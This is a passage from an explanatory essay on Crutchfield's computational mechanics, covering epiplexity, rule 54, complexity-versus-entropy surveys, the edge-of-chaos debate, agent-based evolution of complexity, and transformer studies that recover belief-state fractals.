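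Crutchfield's two accounts of when to move up to a new model class also give different results for his example. The 1994 procedure looks for a finite model, so it requires a new class here because the number of states is infinite. The 2012 criterion is that statistical complexity diverges. This process doesn't meet it, because long runs of 1s are rare enough to keep the statistical complexity at about 2.7 bits.

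This doesn't make structure arbitrary, since anyone who uses the same instrument and model class will get the same answer. *Natural Information Processing*, Sloot, Quax and Gu's commentary on the 1994 paper, describes a similar change in the field. Researchers first looked for the one correct measure of complexity, and later for a measure suited to their context, question and assumptions.

The language of a universal computer can express any computable pattern, and changing from one universal language to another alters the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount. But no algorithm finds the shortest program in every case, so an observer that started with such a language would still have no guaranteed way to find the missing pattern.

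### Observers who are short of time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, do use a universal language, and put the limit on the observer's time instead. They consider only programs *P* that can calculate the probability of data *X*, and generate similar data, within a time limit *T*. The best of these is

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

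This is the sum from the modelling dilemma, where |*P*| is the program's length and the second term is the remaining error. The length of the program that minimizes the sum is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this much time can extract. That program's error is the randomness this observer sees. Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks.

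They tested the idea on rule 54, a cellular automaton that Crutchfield had left unsolved. In 1994 he compared it with rule 18. In both, each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two immediate neighbours. When he filtered out the background of rule 18, only boundaries were left, which wander at random and annihilate each other when they meet. This description is finite, so the procedure stops there. Filtering rule 54 leaves several types of particle with complicated collisions, and he couldn't say whether a finite description existed at that level.

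Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the state of rule 54 many steps ahead. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others worked out the rows in between. When computing power was scarce, direct prediction did better, and its epiplexity rose as the researchers allowed more computation. They think the networks were learning to recognise more kinds of particle and collision. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity fell sharply, probably because these networks had learnt the automaton's short rule and had enough computation to apply it repeatedly.

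This complicates Crutchfield's account of why observers need new concepts. At the onset of chaos, an observer runs out of memory, and a new concept shortens the description. With rule 54, the shortest description already existed but took too long to run, so an observer short of time needs a longer one that includes particles and their collisions. Finzi and colleagues base a definition of emergence on this difference. A system meets the definition if two observers with different time limits find the same amount of structure in a single step, but the one with less time needs a longer program over many steps, and the difference in program length grows without limit as the system gets larger. They haven't proved that Conway's Game of Life meets the definition. They also expect the sudden fall to be unusual, and think that more computation normally reveals more structure in natural data.

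Finzi and colleagues also identify patterns that hierarchical reconstruction would miss. Rule 30 is as short as rule 54 and just as deterministic, but networks trained to predict it many steps ahead made no progress and learned almost no structure. They prove a stronger result for the pseudorandom generators used in cryptography, which stretch a short secret key into a long string. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, the string has nearly maximal randomness and almost no structure for any observer who lacks the key and has a realistic amount of time.

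Crutchfield's procedure wouldn't prompt such an observer to look further. The one-state model of a fair coin fits the string and doesn't grow as more data arrive, so the procedure stops at step 4. A growing model can reveal a missing concept only when the observer's present language captures part of the pattern.

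## Where do complexity and intelligence come from?

The methods described so far begin with an observer that already has a stream of data and a language for modelling it. Crutchfield also wants to explain how the world came to contain such observers. He opens *The Calculi of Emergence* by asking how complexity could arise in a universe with no structure, or in a perfectly ordered one. He frames his answer with an imaginary world of agents that try to predict one another.

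### A world made of agents

The imaginary world as a whole follows deterministic rules. Each agent's environment consists of all the other agents, and its sensors give it only a partial view of what they are doing. The agent uses a series of measurements to build an internal model that predicts what its sensors will register next. It then acts, which changes the environment. Crutchfield supposes that an agent with a better model can exploit more of the regularities around it and is therefore more likely to survive.

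Although the rules are deterministic, the world looks random to an agent living in it. The agent can't sense most of the environment's state and lacks the memory and computing power to work it out. It also tries to predict things that respond to what it does.

An agent's model may be implicit in its behaviour, as in Crutchfield's account of intrinsic emergence. A bacterium that swims towards food by comparing the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago would have such a model. Crutchfield leaves out the chemistry and biology of his agents and keeps only their information processing. He wants anything new that appears to come from the agents' interactions and not from the way a designer built or interpreted them.

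### Why limited resources might drive complexity upwards

An agent at the threshold of innovation is running out of memory, and has to find a more compact kind of model or give up some accuracy. Crutchfield concludes that finite resources "fuel the drive toward higher complexity". He treats a species as a group of agents whose models capture the same regularities, and an innovation splits off a group with a different kind of model. Since the agents are one another's environment, each innovation may also give the others something new to predict, and he considers the process open-ended.

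Besides a shortage of memory, the argument requires that better prediction bring benefits that outweigh the resources the new machinery uses, and that the agents be able to develop a suitable kind of model through the changes they can undergo. Otherwise, agents may do better by saving resources and predicting badly. Many parasites have lost organs that their free-living ancestors had, so saving resources can also make organisms simpler.

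Crutchfield proposes calling the study of how agents' information processing changes "evolutionary mechanics". He hopes it will help with a dispute among biologists about whether the forms of organisms come mainly from natural selection, from historical accident, or from physical and developmental limits on which forms are possible. He thinks biologists need a theory of what biological structure is before they can settle how it arises. But he didn't simulate the world he had imagined, and he acknowledges that the paper deals with modelling, computation and innovation separately.

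Olof Görnerup and Crutchfield came closer in the 2000s with a simulated "soup" of small machines that combined in pairs to make new machines. Organisation built up over several levels without a score imposed from outside, from single machines to networks of machines that kept producing one another. It relied on fairly simple machines that could combine with many others. The simulation is evidence that complexity can grow without an external target, but the machines had no sensors and no environment to predict, so it doesn't test whether the need to predict makes complexity grow.

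### Is complexity greatest between order and chaos?

Early results suggested that complex systems might typically lie between order and randomness. Crutchfield took strings from the logistic map at 193 settings of *r* and plotted their statistical complexity against their randomness. The constant string at one end and the fair-coin string at the other both had zero complexity. Complexity peaked between them, with periodic settings to the left of the peak and chaotic ones to the right. A similar plot of 303 settings for two coupled oscillators also peaked at the border between periodic and chaotic behavior.

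The peak appears some way in from the ordered end only because of how Crutchfield measured randomness. He took the entropy of blocks of 16 symbols and divided by 16. A repeating cycle of eight symbols can produce eight different blocks, which gives an entropy of three bits, so it appears on the plot at 3/16, or about 0.19 bits per symbol, even though its true entropy rate is zero. With longer blocks, all the periodic points move towards the left-hand edge. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield, 2008) accordingly places the logistic map's transition at an entropy rate of zero, which means that complexity in this system is greatest right next to perfect predictability.

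Feldman and colleagues then made the same kind of plot for many other systems. They measured complexity by the excess entropy, which is the amount of information that a process's past shares with its future:

$$E = \lim_{\ell \to \infty} \left[ H(\ell) - h_\mu \, \ell \right]$$

For a repeating cycle, this quantity equals the statistical complexity, and for other processes it can be smaller. Several of their systems are Ising models, which physicists use to study magnets. Each unit in an Ising model points either up or down.

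| System | Cases plotted | Complexity as randomness increases |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic map, chaotic settings | 6,654 | Many values at each level of randomness, above a clear minimum; no upper limit near zero randomness |
| Tent map (a simpler chaotic rule) | 1,200 | One value at each level, falling overall |
| Chain of magnetic units that tend to oppose their neighbours | 100,000 | Maximum falls from two bits to zero |
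| Grid of magnetic units that tend to align, at different temperatures | about 200 | A single rounded peak near 0.57 bits per unit |
| One-dimensional cellular automata | 1,000 of 4.3 billion | No peak; the maximum falls |
| ε-machines with up to five states and even odds at every branch | 36,517 | The maximum of 2.32 bits occurs at randomness from 0 to 0.8 |

Only the grid of aligning magnets has the hump in the middle that the popular idea suggests. Feldman and colleagues conclude that there is no universal curve, and that the plots for different systems aren't even similar in outline. They explain that earlier studies of cellular automata found a sharp transition because those studies measured only single cells and pairs of cells, and varied the rules along one parameter that favoured complex cases. The survey's own samples are also biased, since giving every branch even odds favours machines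 that are both random and complex.

One of those machines shows how randomness and structure can increase together. Imagine a device that works in cycles of five steps. It tosses a fair coin at four of them and always prints a 1 at the fifth. Its entropy rate is 0.8 bits per symbol, but a good forecaster still has to keep track of its place in the cycle, which takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the cycle has *p* steps and all but one are coin tosses,

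$$h_\mu = \frac{p-1}{p}, \qquad E = \log_2 p$$

As *p* grows, the randomness approaches its maximum of one bit per symbol and the complexity increases without limit. A fully predictable cycle can also be arbitrarily complex if it is long enough. The only part of the general claim that still holds is that a constant string and a fair coin both have zero complexity.

### Do natural systems move towards the border?

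In the early 1990s, several researchers proposed that computation, adaptation or life itself belongs at the "edge of chaos". Crutchfield rejected this in 1994, writing that there is "absolutely no general need" for high computational capability to lie near such an edge, and that natural systems are not generally constrained to move there. He gave language as one example. A text with an entropy rate of zero would give its reader no new information, so a useful language has to stay well away from the border where the entropy rate vanishes.

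In the closing remarks of *Between order and chaos*, however, Crutchfield describes a tendency for natural systems to balance order and chaos and "to move to the interface between predictability and uncertainty". But he also says in the review that the edge-of-chaos pattern holds only for particular classes of system.

The two positions are compatible if "interface" means any mixture of structure and randomness. An organism needs some stability to remember anything and some variety to cope with surprises. But in that sense the claim applies to almost every living thing and predicts very little. If the interface is a specific boundary, such as the onset of chaos, the later statement contradicts the earlier one, and the 2008 survey gives the later one no general support.

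Crutchfield suggests postulating a force that drives nature towards "successively more sophisticated and qualitatively different intrinsic computation". His evidence is that there were once no systems that tried to model themselves, and now there are. He calls it an outstanding puzzle how lifeless matter could have such a drive.

The change he points to is real, but it could have happened without a force. Life began close to the minimum possible complexity, so the first lineages had little room to become simpler. Even if later gains and losses were equally common, some lineages would become more complex by chance, and the complexity of the most complex organism alive would tend to rise. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this argument against the idea of progress in evolution. To detect a force, one would need to follow many lineages that started well above the minimum and find that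 they gained computational power more often than they lost it. Limited resources might cause such a bias towards gains, but Crutchfield presents no measurements showing that it exists.

### What does Crutchfield say about intelligence?

Crutchfield writes far more about prediction and memory than about intelligence by name. One of his most direct statements about intelligence came in a 1990s dispute in cognitive science, when some researchers wanted to describe thought with the mathematics of continuously changing systems instead of as computation. Crutchfield (1998), in *Dynamical Embodiments of Computation in Cognitive Processes*, replied that dynamics is "not enough for cognition" and cannot replace an account of how the brain processes information. He thought the two approaches were compatible, because one can analyse any dynamical system into its intrinsic computational components.

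In *A Complex-Systems Perspective on the “Computation vs. Dynamics” Debate in Cognitive Science*, Mitchell illustrates the point with the evolved cellular automata. A purely dynamical account treats the ring of 149 cells as one point moving through a space of 149 dimensions. It can establish that the ring ends up all black or all white, but it leaves out how the ring arrives at the right colour, which depends on what the particles do before the ring settles. Mitchell uses the experiment only as a simple case in which a complete explanation needs both kinds of description, and says it wasn't meant as a model of cognition.

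Crutchfield has also studied versions of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that gets useful work out of heat by observing individual molecules. His 2016 paper with Alec Boyd refers in its title to "the intelligence of thermodynamic systems" and uses statistical complexity to measure the least memory such a demon needs. *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) gives an example of an engine that has to learn. The engine has two memory states and receives 100 symbols from a source with five states. While learning, it switches between extracting work and failing to extract any, with occasional chance fluctuations that run against the second law of thermodynamics.

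Crutchfield and Jurgens call their agents "cognitive" in the literal sense that they process information. This definition is broad, and they mention research that treats bacteria as predictors of their environment. Each agent has an ε-machine that models its surroundings, and uses it to interpret each observation as it arrives. Agents with different models can therefore interpret the same measurement differently, and an agent with the wrong model will be misled. Crutchfield and Jurgens show that if the environment's statistics don't change and the agent observes it through a fixed-length window, the statistics of the agent's interpretations don't change either. Another part of the agent could then rely on these interpretations as a signal.

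The agent of 2025 is much more limited than those imagined in 1994. It takes no actions, and neither its model nor the statistics of its environment change. Crutchfield and Jurgens leave removing these restrictions to later papers. So the formal theory describes the memory and models that an intelligent agent would need for prediction, but does not yet cover how the agent chooses what to do or invents a new concept.

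### Keeping track of a hidden coin

Even an agent with a correct model has to work out what state its environment is in. This can take much more memory than one would guess from the environment itself. Crutchfield gives the example of a source with two hidden states, A and B:

- In A, the source prints a 1, and then either stays in A or moves to B.
- In B, it either prints a 1 and stays in B, or prints a 0 and moves to A.

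Each option has probability one half, so the sequence of hidden states is exactly like a series of fair coin tosses. The observer sees only the printed symbols, which form the same process that the fully chaotic logistic map produced when Crutchfield moved the dividing line of his instrument.

A 0 tells the observer that the source is now in A. Suppose *n* ones follow. The source may have stayed in A throughout, which can happen in one way, or it may have moved to B at any of the *n* steps. All these histories are equally likely, and therefore

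$$\Pr(\text{B} \mid n) = \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad \Pr(\text{next symbol is } 0 \mid n) = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{n}{2n+2}$$

| Ones since the last 0 | Probability of A | Probability of B | Chance that a 0 comes next | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 5/64 |

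The table has infinitely many rows, one for each causal state already found for this process. Each causal state is a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the hidden states. Even an observer who knows the exact rules of the two-state source can't predict it as well with fewer causal states.

The entropy rate of the printed symbols is about 0.68 bits, far from the border of predictability, and Crutchfield uses the source as a counterexample to the edge of chaos. The counterexample is slightly awkward because he also says that the observer has in effect chosen the wrong instrument. Someone who could see A and B directly would have nothing to remember. The five-step cycle is a counterexample without this complication. The hidden source also shows that an agent may need a complex model of a simple world because its senses are poor. Crutchfield expects evolution to favour good sensors for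 this reason.

With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point. For some sources, the points that represent an ideal predictor's beliefs form a fractal.

In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues looked for such a fractal inside a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models. They trained a small one to predict the next symbol from a source with three hidden states and three symbols. They then calculated the ideal predictor's belief for each context and fitted a linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. With another source, some beliefs differed only in their predictions for symbols after the next one, and the network's layers together distinguished these too. In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues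 found that a transformer's first layer makes a restricted version of the ideal belief update, because it combines past symbols in parallel, and that later layers refine the result.

These experiments support Crutchfield's view that good predictors build models of what they predict. Nobody gave the networks the hidden states, and training rewarded only predicting the next symbol. But the experiments did not involve innovation, since each source had a small, fixed number of hidden states and the researchers had fixed the network's design in advance. They also knew which fractal to look for, so by Crutchfield's classification they guessed a pattern and then verified it. To test for intrinsic emergence, researchers would have to alter the beliefs inside a network and see whether its predictions changed to match, much as altering the checkerboard in the evolved automata showed whether it affected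 their answers. Even then, the people who trained the network would have chosen the task of predicting.
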